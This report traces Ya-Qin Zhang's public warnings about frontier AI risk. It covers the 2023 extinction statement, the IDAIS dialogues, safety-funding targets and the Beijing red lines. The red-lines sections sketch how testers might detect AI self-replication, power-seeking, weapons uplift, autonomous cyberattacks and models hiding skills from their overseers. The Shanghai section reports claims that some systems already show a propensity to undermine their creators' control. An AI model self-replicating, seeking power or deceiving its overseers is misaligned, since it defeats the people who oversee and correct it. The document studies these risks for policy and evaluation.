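# Zhang Yaqin on Frontier AI Risk and Safety Investment

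## Zhang's background and his first public warnings in 2023

Zhang Yaqin, who publishes in English as Ya-Qin Zhang, is a Chinese-American computer scientist, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu and the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Since 2023 he has publicly warned about extreme risks from AI, signed several international statements about them and pressed companies and governments to fund more safety research. He is easy to confuse with Zhang Hongjiang, another Chinese computer scientist, who signed one of the same statements in 2023.

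Most of these warnings concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In 2023 these included GPT-4, the OpenAI model then used in ChatGPT. Extinction-level risk is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all or nearly all people. Many writers prefer the slightly broader term existential risk, which can also include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

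### Career and institute

Zhang entered university at twelve, took a doctorate in electrical engineering at George Washington University and became known for his work on video compression. He spent 16 years at Microsoft, where he ran its Beijing research laboratory and later chaired Microsoft China, and was president of Baidu from September 2014 to October 2019, according to Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management (Tsinghua SEM, 2023). The World Economic Forum's profile page, *Ya-Qin Zhang*, lists him as chairman since 2018 of the Apollo alliance, a group of companies working on self-driving cars. News reports usually count him as a Chinese signatory, and he does work in China, but Tsinghua AIR's report for 2025 records that he received the Chinese Government Friendship Award, an honour for foreign experts.

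Zhang founded Tsinghua AIR in 2020. Its stated mission is to use AI to upgrade industry and advance society, partly by training future leaders of AI companies. Its researchers work on robots, driverless cars, networked devices, energy-saving computing and medicine, including drug discovery. In Tsinghua AIR's *2023 Summer Davos* (2023), a transcript of a panel in Tianjin that June, Zhang explained that real road accidents are too rare to supply enough training data for driverless cars, so the laboratory used generative AI to create unusual ones. It had also built a biomedical model with 1.6 billion parameters and was putting large models onto phones and robots. He told the audience that putting models onto these devices "poses significant risks", because joining the information world to the physical and biological worlds would create many safety problems.

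Zhang was warning about technology his own institute was building. He had commercial reasons to want AI in wide use, which makes his warnings somewhat more credible. His calls for more safety funding, however, align with his interests, since the dean of a research institute stands to gain if companies and governments fund more safety research.

Zhang's concern about AI predates ChatGPT. At an online World Economic Forum session in January 2021, reported in Tsinghua AIR's *张亚勤院长* (2021), he named three things that would make AI ethics work, and put awareness among leaders first. By 19 May 2023 he had taken a stronger position. In CGTN's *AI safety and responsibility above all else* (2023), a short item from China's state broadcaster, he said that nations need to put AI safety and responsibility above all technical and industrial advances.

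### The extinction statement of May 2023

Eleven days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a signed, one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center deliberately kept it short. According to the preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the Center wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously.

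Because the statement is so short, its signatories commit themselves to very little. They give no probability or date, do not describe how AI might kill everyone, and propose no measures. They rank the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could accept as readily as someone who put it at one in two. The open letter of March 2023, whose signatories included Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, had been far more specific, calling for a six-month moratorium on developing next-generation systems, as Meyer (2023) noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*.

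*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the one-sentence statement. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader from Meta signed, and that the center's staff verified signatures by email or personal contact.

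Very few signatories worked in China. TechNode, a technology news site, counted three: Zhang, his Tsinghua colleague Xianyuan Zhan, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Center's later list also includes Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute and Alvin Wang Graylin, the China president of the electronics company HTC. Zeng published his reasons within the week, in the newspaper *Global Times* and elsewhere. Zeng (2023) argued in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* that countries should jointly guard safety while sharing the benefits, so that AI can develop steadily.

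### Why Zhang signed

In an interview that summer in Tsinghua University's alumni magazine (Tsinghua University, 2023), Zhang said he had refused to sign the March letter because he thought research was hard to stop. If one company or country paused, others could carry on. He said he signed the May statement because researchers who were unaware of the risk would not take it seriously, and AI research that got out of control would be catastrophic. Once people were aware of the risk, he expected governments, companies and universities to watch AI as they watch nuclear weapons and COVID-19.

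Zhang's argument is mostly about how a warning affects the people who hear it. He gave no probability of extinction, and he remarked that the organisers had picked a very conspicuous word. Elsewhere in the interview, he said a self-aware AI was unlikely to end up controlling humanity, as robots do in Hollywood films. When the interviewer pressed him on whether AI could ever have feelings, he conceded that he was not certain. He said that nobody knows how human consciousness arises, so each person has to choose what to believe, and he chose not to believe that AI could have feelings.

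That is compatible with the text he had signed, despite the apparent tension, because a system can do enormous damage without an inner life. Zhang warned that engineers often know what a model does without knowing why, and said they should therefore be conservative about using it in banks, physical machinery or other critical systems. Although he doubted that AI would take over, he forecast that in five years it would beat people at problems in mathematics and science, and he expected it to prove some conjectures that people cannot.

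Zhang was more specific about remedies than about the threat. He said humanity needs both the wisdom to invent technology and the wisdom to steer it, and that the second had fallen behind. He wanted engineers to work on alignment (getting AI systems to follow human values and intentions) as well as new capabilities. He also said a machine should never be legally responsible for what it does; a person or company must be, much as drivers, carmakers and insurers are after a crash. He welcomed government regulation even if it slowed the field down.

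On 8 June, Zhang hosted Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of Cambridge. He credited Tegmark, along with Musk, with starting the March letter, and Krueger with starting the rival May statement. Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023) attributes several warnings to the three men jointly: researchers cannot explain how AI works, its behaviour may therefore surprise them, and companies pursuing profit let safety research fall behind. The report attributes to Zhang alone only his "3R" principles, that AI should be responsive, resilient and responsible, and his view that ethics and values belong above technology. He was more optimistic at a Tsinghua graduation ceremony on 25 June, where he told students that machines would be friends and assistants to humanity, given "proper control and governance".

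### The meeting at Ditchley Park

Zhang objected that rivals would not observe a pause. The obvious rivals are China and the United States, and because their governments are on bad terms, unofficial contact between their scientists is more useful. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) makes the case for such contact through track II meetings, where participants may have links to their governments but speak for themselves. If each side believes the other will skip safety measures, each has a reason to skip them too. A published record that experts in both countries fear the same outcome weakens that belief. The report cites nuclear arms control, where international networks of experts seem to have helped governments cooperate.

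Guest and colleagues also saw a danger that officials might treat such a meeting as private meddling in foreign policy, and that participants might take home ideas for building stronger systems. Their case is partly an insider's, since Heide signed the Ditchley statement and handled its press enquiries. Still, official talks have been slow enough to support it. As late as May 2026, the two governments were only considering whether to put AI on the agenda of a leaders' summit, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the newsletter Pekingnology. By then, scholars from both countries had already discussed existential risk at a public meeting on Capitol Hill, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

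The first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) took place on 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Its conveners were Zhang, Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, another Turing Award winner. The non-profit FAR.AI ran the event with Russell's research centre and the Ditchley Foundation. FAR.AI Staff (2023), in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, said the event was meant to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for cooperation against worst-case outcomes, including human extinction.

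Nineteen people signed the joint statement, which the organisers released on 31 October, just ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the full text. Four of the signatories held posts in China: Zhang, Yao, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, then listed as chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI.

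Here the signatories did describe how things could go wrong. They said that people can easily get round the safety filters on existing systems, and that these systems might soon help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. Future systems might escape human control altogether, and even a system that does what its designers want could destabilise or disempower existing institutions. They concluded from these dangers that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version is firmer, with *jiang* (将), "will", where the English has "may". It still describes only a risk, though, and neither version gives a probability.

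### What the signatories proposed

The policy proposals were a response to governments' inability to see what developers were doing. The signatories wanted mandatory registration for anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. Governments would monitor large data centres and track AI incidents, and independent auditors would check the security and safety of frontier models. Developers would also give the authorities their risk assessments and their predictions of how a system would behave, both in outside tests and after release. Regulators could then compare the predictions with what happened to find out whether a company understands its own product.

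The red lines are behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should have. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it and all its copies down immediately. Governments would cooperate to create and preserve the ability to do this. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross a red line. Under the Chinese text, which is again stricter, developers "must" prove this to get regulators' approval, a requirement close to licensing.

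The signatories set no figure for the capability threshold and did not name the red lines, which were not named until the IDAIS meetings of 2024. Shutting down every copy of a model is much harder once its developer has published it for anyone to download, because the copies then run on machines the developer does not control. Registering the copies would help only where their owners comply.

Zhang thought research could not be paused, yet he signed the Ditchley rules, which could halt a training run. Unlike a voluntary pause, which binds only the companies that agree to it, the rules would bind every developer in a country that adopted them. The signatories wanted governments to coordinate to "rein in reckless competition". Zhang's objection to a pause still applies to any country that stays out.

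### Signing and saying

A signature on a text like this shows that the signatory accepted it as a whole and was willing to have that known. He might not have chosen each clause or ranked them as the text does, and his signature doesn't indicate how likely he thinks the worst outcome is. Attendance is weaker evidence of his views, since more than twenty people came to Ditchley and, according to Tsinghua AIR, only some of them signed. As a convener, Zhang probably had more influence on the wording than most. Guest and colleagues add that closer ties to government may limit what participants from Chinese institutions can say, which is a reason not to read much into Zhang's silences.

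His signature is still somewhat informative, because he had declined to sign another text a few months earlier and could explain why. The press release also quotes each convener separately. Bengio and Russell insisted that developers prove their systems safe before building or deploying them. Yao spoke of working together as a global community. Zhang called it crucial for governments and companies to "invest heavily in frontier AI safety research and engineering". This matches the statement's closing demand that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, though Zhang gave no figure.

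In 2024 he endorsed some of the Ditchley proposals more directly. A text published by Tsinghua AIR, written in the first person as Zhang, advises governments to require registration and to ensure that a system can be shut down with all its copies, in almost the same words as the Ditchley proposals. It leaves out the independent audits, the monitoring of data centres and the duty to satisfy regulators during training.

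## 2024: Zhang's layers of risk and the share of AI funds for safety

On 24 March 2024, five months after the Ditchley meeting, Zhang spoke at the China Development Forum, an annual Beijing conference hosted by a research centre of China's State Council. He expected industries to use large AI models widely within five years and sorted the resulting risks into three layers. He also wanted more research into those risks and, according to one news report, asked developers to spend 10% of their funds on it.

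### Three layers of risk

The China Development Research Foundation, which organised the conference, published a record of the session. In it, Zhang's first layer of risk is in the world of information, where models make errors and spread falsehoods. The second comes when AI moves from software into machines such as robots and cars, which Zhang calls physical intelligence, and into living bodies and brains, which he calls biological intelligence. The third comes when people connect large models to the economy, the financial system, the armed forces and the power grid.

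Zhang's argument that risk grows starts from hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. Software already has this fault, and he expected it to spread with the technology. His argument also relies on a step he left unstated, which is that a false sentence usually does harm only when somebody believes it, while a driverless car acts on its own mistakes, often before anyone can check them. Yicai, a Chinese business news service, reported that he considered the risk still manageable but expected it to rise rapidly in the physical and biological stages.

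In a 2024 text from Tsinghua AIR, Zhang divides the layers differently. He moves finance and the military into the second layer, with robots, and says the risk there will grow exponentially as models become an operating system for many industries. His third layer is existential risk, which he again compares with nuclear weapons and pandemics. The forum's summary of his remarks does not mention existential risk, although two other speakers in the same session described AI as a matter of human survival. Zhang may not have raised it in a short talk, or the organisers may have cut it.

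The forum version is useful to a regulator, who can ask what a model controls and set rules accordingly. It is a weaker guide to the worst outcomes, because an AI system can do great damage through software alone. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) described systems that might copy themselves across server networks, exploit security flaws in the computers behind banks and governments, and win people's trust to gain influence. Zhang was one of the paper's 25 authors, so he presumably accepts this point.

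### Five recommendations and a timeline

At the forum Zhang made five proposals: labels for AI-generated content, a register tying each robot to a responsible owner, tiered regulation, more risk research, and red lines. In an essay dated 6 June, which Tsinghua AIR published, he merged the first two and added international cooperation. The five recommendations were then:

1. Sort models into tiers, restrict the settings in which companies may use frontier models, and test the models for safety, reliability and privacy. Medicine and driving would have strict standards.
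2. Label AI-generated content and digital humans as platforms label advertisements, and tie every robot to a person or company that answers for what it does.
3. Spend at least 10% of investment in large models on research into AI risk.
4. Set red lines, for which Zhang borrowed examples from a statement he had signed in Beijing that March.
5. Cooperate across borders through joint laboratories, common technical standards and a coordinating mechanism for data privacy and security.

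The third recommendation applies to companies, national foundations and research institutions, a wider group than the developers in Yicai's report. The money would pay for policy research, including on regulation and international cooperation, and for technical research, such as on models whose reasoning people can inspect. In the other Tsinghua AIR text, Zhang insisted that technical staff start on risk research immediately. He said some technologists believed engineers should finish the technology first and let governments regulate it afterwards, but he rejected this view because it might be too late by then.

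In June 2024, Zhang expected general AI, meaning AI with broad human-level ability, in 15 to 20 years, or between 2039 and 2044. He would judge it by a "new Turing test", an extension of Alan Turing's proposal that a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human. Zhang thought ChatGPT had passed the original test. He expected AI to pass the new one within five years for language, images, sound and video, within ten for action in the physical world, and within twenty for biological intelligence, which includes brain-computer interfaces and drug development.

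Zhang's forecast for general AI is that distant largely because his definition requires it to work in physical bodies as well as in software. Bengio and colleagues used a looser standard, systems that outperform people "across many critical domains", and urged readers to take seriously the possibility of such systems within the current decade or the next. The two forecasts are compatible, but under Zhang's own timeline software would be very capable by 2029, which leaves much less time for safety research than his date for general AI suggests.

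He repeated the recommendations on 5 July at a safety forum within the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Concordia AI (2024), which hosted the forum, lists his concerns as loss of control, misuse, AI in physical machines and existential risk from general AI. This time he applied the 10% to AI research and development. At the same event, Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported one third. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab described the laboratory's "45-degree law", under which safety and capability should advance at roughly the same rate. Zhang's figure was the lowest of the three, although the 45-degree law is about progress more than budgets.

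### A tenth or a third

Zhang had already endorsed a much larger share. The Ditchley statement of October 2023 asked leading developers to devote at least a third to safety, and in May 2024 Bengio and colleagues asked the same of major technology companies and public funders. As evidence that safety was neglected, they cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about it.

They wanted to fund two kinds of work. The first was research towards AI that is reliably safe:

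- oversight methods that a capable system cannot fool with false but convincing output
- robustness in unfamiliar situations
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
- ways to reduce bias and reflect the values of many populations
- preparation for failures so far seen only in theory or the laboratory, such as a system that interferes with its own shutdown mechanism.

The second was research that would help governments manage systems that might still be unsafe. It included tests for dangerous capabilities and for a system's tendency to use them, better risk assessment, and defences against AI-enabled attacks. Bengio and colleagues argued that making models bigger would probably not be enough to solve these problems, and said they did not know whether technical work could solve them in time.

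The gap is hard to explain as a change of mind, given the dates. Zhang signed the statement from the second IDAIS meeting, held in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, which repeated the call for a third. Two weeks later he asked for 10%. The paper appeared on 20 May and his essay, with "10%+", on 6 June. He gives no reason for the lower number in either of his written versions.

The two demands are technically compatible, because both are minimums and spending a third meets both. They may also differ in scope, since Zhang's 10% is for research into risk, while the third in the paper also covers "ethical use". My best guess is that he chose a number that Chinese companies and funders might accept, but nothing he wrote confirms it.

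Later IDAIS statements did not repeat the fraction. The Venice statement of September 2024 called for international safety funds that would grow to a significant part of world AI research spending, but it gave no percentage. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) summarises the statement as a call to treat AI safety as a global public good. Tsinghua AIR reported that the London meeting of April 2026 was about AI-enabled attacks.

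Neither number is based on a calculation of how much research the problem needs. Supporters have instead compared AI with other dangerous technologies. In September 2026 Zhang Hongjiang, who had also signed the Ditchley statement, told Yicai that a Berkeley professor had asked the first IDAIS meeting how much of the research money for nuclear power stations goes to safety. The reporter guessed 95%, which is not evidence of real nuclear budgets. Zhang Hongjiang argued that one accident at Chernobyl caused decades of harm and that spending on AI safety research is far too low.

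The comparison with nuclear power supports spending a high share of AI funds on safety, but it does not establish a specific percentage. A reactor that leaks has failed, so much of nuclear engineering is safety engineering, and the costs of the two are hard to separate. AI companies can sell a model whose workings they do not understand, which is a reason to set money aside for safety. But this difference also means that the nuclear percentage, even if someone measured it, would not apply directly to AI.

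### Money and compute

Consider a developer with a research and development budget of $3 billion. Zhang's 10% would be $300 million, or $1 for safety against $9 for everything else. One third would be $1 billion, or $1 against $2. These are no longer large sums for a leading company. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so $3 billion would last it about a month. (Compute is time on the specialised chips that train and run models.)

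The amount depends heavily on what spending the percentage is applied to. In his essay, Zhang applied it to investment in large models, which could include the cost of serving customers, whereas at WAIC he applied it to research and development. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. A tenth would be $970 million of all expenses, but only $410 million of training expenses.

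The safety share also changes if it is measured in compute instead of money. Suppose the developer with $3 billion spends $2 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff and other costs, and its safety teams spend $200 million of their $300 million on staff and $100 million on compute. The developer has met the 10% target in money, but only 5% of its compute goes to safety.

A one-third rule based on compute would require $667 million of chip time. At the same two-to-one ratio of staff to chip spending, the safety teams would also need $1.33 billion for staff, more than the developer's total spending on staff and other costs. So the rule would push them towards chip-heavy experiments, even if others were more useful. A rule based on money would let researchers choose how to divide their budget between chips and staff.

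### What developers have promised and spent

In July 2023, before Zhang proposed his share, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date", over four years, to controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from half a dozen sources that the team responsible, Superalignment, never received close to that amount. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, three weeks before Zhang's essay.

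One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. It was also a share of only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. By You's estimate, OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. If its total compute grew at that rate, 5% of the 2023 amount would be 1.7% of the total a year later and 0.2% after three years. Zhang's version would not shrink in this way, because it is a share of current investment.

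Kahn's sources were describing one team, and OpenAI did other safety work elsewhere in the company. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who led OpenAI, said after the team's collapse that they wanted rigorous testing of each new model. Such testing counts as safety spending under a broad definition. The promise failed mainly because executives could refuse the team's requests without breaking any stated rule.

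The best recent figure comes from Anthropic, where safety work took about 6% of AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is below Zhang's 10% and less than a fifth of the one-third target. However, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, as ITHome's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported, so the share of compute does not directly measure total effort. In the worked example, safety took 5% of compute but 10% of the money. Anthropic could therefore be meeting Zhang's target in money. The figure also covers only one week at one company.

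Although publication counts are easier to collect, they are harder to interpret. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. Commenters pointed out that Finke had missed a separate Anthropic website for alignment research. A more basic problem is that companies keep most of their work on improving language models secret and publish safety research more freely, so safety's share of their published work may be well above its share of their spending. The 1–3% estimate for the whole field has similar limits, since a paper may cost a few thousand dollars or many millions.

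### What would count, and who would check

A company that must spend 10% on safety has an incentive to label other work as safety research. Work at Zhang's own institute, Tsinghua AIR, shows how broadly the label could be applied. The institute's report for the first half of 2025 covers driverless cars, drug discovery, data-centre cooling and methods for training language models, and presents none of it as AI safety research. Yet one project, with the Chinese company DeepSeek, improved reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Developers use such scoring to help align models with what people want and also to make them more capable. The driving research should prevent crashes, but would do little about loss of control over frontier AI.

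In the 2024 text, Zhang said that AIR had made notable progress on governance and risk research, but he named no project. Because his recommendation covers research institutions, it seems to apply to AIR too, at least for its work on large models. The 2025 report does not break down spending, so it does not show whether AIR meets the 10%. The half-year list of highlights includes no safety projects, which is weak evidence that there were none, but the omission is somewhat at odds with Zhang's advice to others.

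Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, address the same boundary between safety and capability research, but for rules that would limit research into stronger models. They consider a perfect classification infeasible, so they propose treating doubtful work as capability research and ignoring work that uses little compute. Their treatment of doubtful work suits a safety floor well, since it stops a company from counting its reward models twice, but the compute exemption suits it badly because plenty of useful safety research needs little compute.

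Zhang's two written versions name no auditor or penalty. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that companies log all their computing work in a database, publish totals by category and let auditors check the records. They thought the basic method was too easy to cheat, but argued that extra measures could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the error would be more than half of Zhang's 10%. Auditors could then distinguish a company spending a third on safety from one spending 5%, but they might not be able to distinguish 10% from 5%.

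Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor figures such as the compute split. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that six AI and chip companies also accepted independent audits of their safety controls in a White House accord in September 2026. The accord does not specify what share of compute should go to safety.

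### Whether a fixed share buys safety

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, also modelled what extra safety compute would achieve. The imagined company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers the chance of losing control of AI. Half of the initial learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company learns from models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns. If *s* is the safety share of all compute, the speed of learning relative to the start is

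½ + ½√(*s* / 0.05).

This formula allows a rough comparison of Zhang's two numbers. The company already uses 5 of its 55 points of research compute for safety, or 9%. Raising that share to 10% would speed up learning by only about 2%, while raising it to a third, with customers keeping their 45%, would speed it up by about 46%. A company that starts lower, as Anthropic apparently does, would gain more from the 10% rule. But if Gan's starting point is realistic, Zhang's 10% figure would mostly stop companies from cutting safety work and do little to expand it.

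Gan's results are also evidence against keeping the share constant. The main scenario uses an assumption from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If customers give up enough compute to keep safety's share at 14.8% throughout, the chance falls to 58%. If they give up the same total but the company concentrates safety work early, starting with more than a third of its compute, the chance falls to 51%, because early knowledge reduces all later risk. These probabilities follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts, but starting early also has an advantage when the initial risk is 25%.

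A fixed rule, however, has an advantage when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. Gan compared the best rule chosen in advance with the best rule chosen with full knowledge, across 13 possible ways that safety research might work. In the ten where safety work did not also advance capability, choosing in advance raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points. Where safety work did advance capability, the increase reached about 6 points in the main case. The difficulty of classifying work on reward models therefore matters for risk as well as for accounting.

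A floor also measures only spending, so a company can meet it with poor research. Bengio and colleagues also wanted developers to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits, and wanted regulators to employ experts to examine it. That tests the result directly, but nobody yet has reliable methods for making such a case for a very capable system, and developing them is part of what the money is for. I think the strongest argument for a floor is that it would pay for methods regulators could later require. Zhang's June essay points in that direction, since it puts the 10% alongside an evaluation system for frontier models, but he did not make the funding depend on what the research produced.

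## 2024 and 2025: the red lines Zhang signed

The red lines that Zhang recommended in his June 2024 essay came from the IDAIS meeting in Beijing that March. The Ditchley signatories had not specified their red lines, but the scientists in Beijing named five in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024): self-replication and self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and deception.

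Twenty-four people signed the list of red lines, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Besides Zhang, they included Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The newsletter pointed out that the text has no binding requirements, so neither company had promised anything. The next day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials. The organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), says the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but mentions no commitment.

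### The five lines and how to test them

The signatories described each red line in a sentence or two. They wanted researchers to turn the lines into tests before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them, but they didn't describe any test procedures. Readers can still work out roughly what the tests would involve.

The replication line forbids any system that can reproduce or upgrade itself without explicit human "approval and assistance". To test for replication, a tester could put an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with tools) on an isolated network with a second, empty computer. The agent crosses the line if it can find its own model files, get into the other machine, move the files there and start a working copy. The result depends on how well the tester guards the files, since copying an unprotected file takes little skill. To test for self-improvement,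 the tester could ask the agent to build a new system at least as capable as itself. Because the line requires assistance as well as approval, a system that could build its successor alone would cross it even with its owner's approval, so the line, read literally, rules out fully automated AI research.

Power-seeking is the vaguest of the five red lines because the signatories ruled out actions that "unduly increase" a system's power and influence. A tester could give an agent a long task in a simulated company, leave administrator passwords and spare money within reach, and count how often it takes more than the task requires, but someone would have to decide what the task requires. For example, an agent that books flights needs a payment card but not the right to approve its own expenses.

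The weapons red line forbids systems that would make people substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or that would breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers usually measure how much a system helps with an uplift study. They randomly assign some people to work with the AI system and the internet, and others with the internet alone, then compare their results on harmless stand-in tasks. If 10 out of 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 25 out of 100 succeed with the system as well, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The signatories did not say how much uplift counts as substantial. The result also depends on who takes part, because advice that is useless to a virologist may be decisive for a beginner. A model that could give the answer but refuses provides no uplift until somebody gets round the refusal, so testers have to try that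 too. The London statement of 2026, published by Tsinghua AIR, cites controlled trials of this kind that found substantial uplift in planning virology work.

The red line on cyberattacks rules out any system that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A tester could build a replica of a company's network, tell an agent to break in and record how far it gets without human help. Because the replica holds nothing of value, the tester would then have to estimate the losses, and the statement sets no figure for "serious". Defenders also want similar skills for finding flaws in their own networks, so a strict reading would deny them the best tools.

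Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines. The other tests depend on this one, since a model that could hide its hacking skill would pass the hacking test. To measure how well testers detect such deception, one team can train some models to hide a known skill, and a second team, which isn't told which models these are, tries to identify them. If the second team often fails, passing the other tests is weak evidence that a model is safe. Even if it succeeds, it may be worse at catching deception that a model developed without being trained to deceive.

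### What a system can do and what it does

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception limit what a system is able to do, while the one on power-seeking limits what it actually does. This difference affects how much a test can prove.

When a red line limits what a system is able to do, testers can show in a laboratory, before anyone is harmed, that a system has crossed it by getting the system to succeed once. A failure is weaker evidence that the system is within the limit, because more skilful testers might have got it to succeed.

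A limit on behaviour requires an estimate of how often something happens. If a system crosses the line in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that *n* independent test runs all look clean is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose an AI system crosses a red line once in 1,000 runs. Testers who run it 300 times have a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A company that runs it a million times a day should expect about 1,000 crossings daily. Testers would need about 3,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, and even that assumes the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

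Limits on ability are therefore safer, but they also forbid systems that would have behaved well. People who restate the red lines often blur the difference between ability and action. The organisers' press release describes a ban on systems that "can" seek power, while the statement bans only power-seeking actions. An article by the World Economic Forum (2025), which cites the Beijing statement as a similar idea, changes the replication line from a limit on ability to a limit on "engaging in unauthorized self-replication". The Forum's wording would allow a company to sell a model that can copy itself as long as it does not, while the wording Zhang signed would forbid anyone from having such a model.

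### Venice: what to do when tests are not enough

For enforcement, the Beijing signatories repeated the Ditchley demands for registration and for proof from developers, which could be experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They also proposed giving countries access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard.

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with how to put this into practice. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) expresses less confidence in testing, which it says gives only "a coarse-grained understanding of a model". The signatories therefore proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to make a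 safety case, and governments could forbid further training until independent experts approved that case. Auditors would get access to the developer's staff, systems and records. After release, automatic checks would shut a model down safely if somebody used it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

They also wanted national authorities to prepare for emergencies together through an international body. The authorities would agree on model registration, incident reports, warning signs and contingency plans. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University who signed the statement, explained why in a New York Times article reprinted by Portside's *Sunday Science*. If models started to improve themselves six months from now, she asked, "who are you going to call?"

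The third proposal was research into ways for a government to verify the safety claims of developers, and perhaps those of another government. Possible methods included independent audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories wanted methods that protect privacy, which matters because neither China nor the United States is likely to show its rival how its best models work.

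Gardels printed a slightly different version of the text in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In his version, a safety case should show "a low probability of harm", while in the official version it should give a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists. His version also includes the one-third funding target, which the official version lacks. Gardels may have had an earlier draft, in which case the signatories dropped the target late.

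In the organisers' release on the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang said that the dialogues had improved understanding of extreme risks, and that their statements had been "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's. Zhang had helped to found the dialogues, and the release does not name any policy that drew on them.

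Some indirect evidence supports his claim. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, partly to years of Chinese scientists taking part in international forums and statements. Its examples include the 2023 extinction statement, which Zhang signed. In 2026 President Xi Jinping called for "early warning and emergency response systems" for AI, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). His call resembles the Venice proposals, but governments make emergency plans for many dangers, and Xi may have had other sources.

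### Shanghai and two open letters

The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025 and focused on deception and loss of control. According to IDAIS, the signatories concluded that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. The Beijing red line on deception requires a system to mislead its overseers consistently. The signatories' conclusion does not establish that any system had crossed it, because the known cases are ones that researchers caught.

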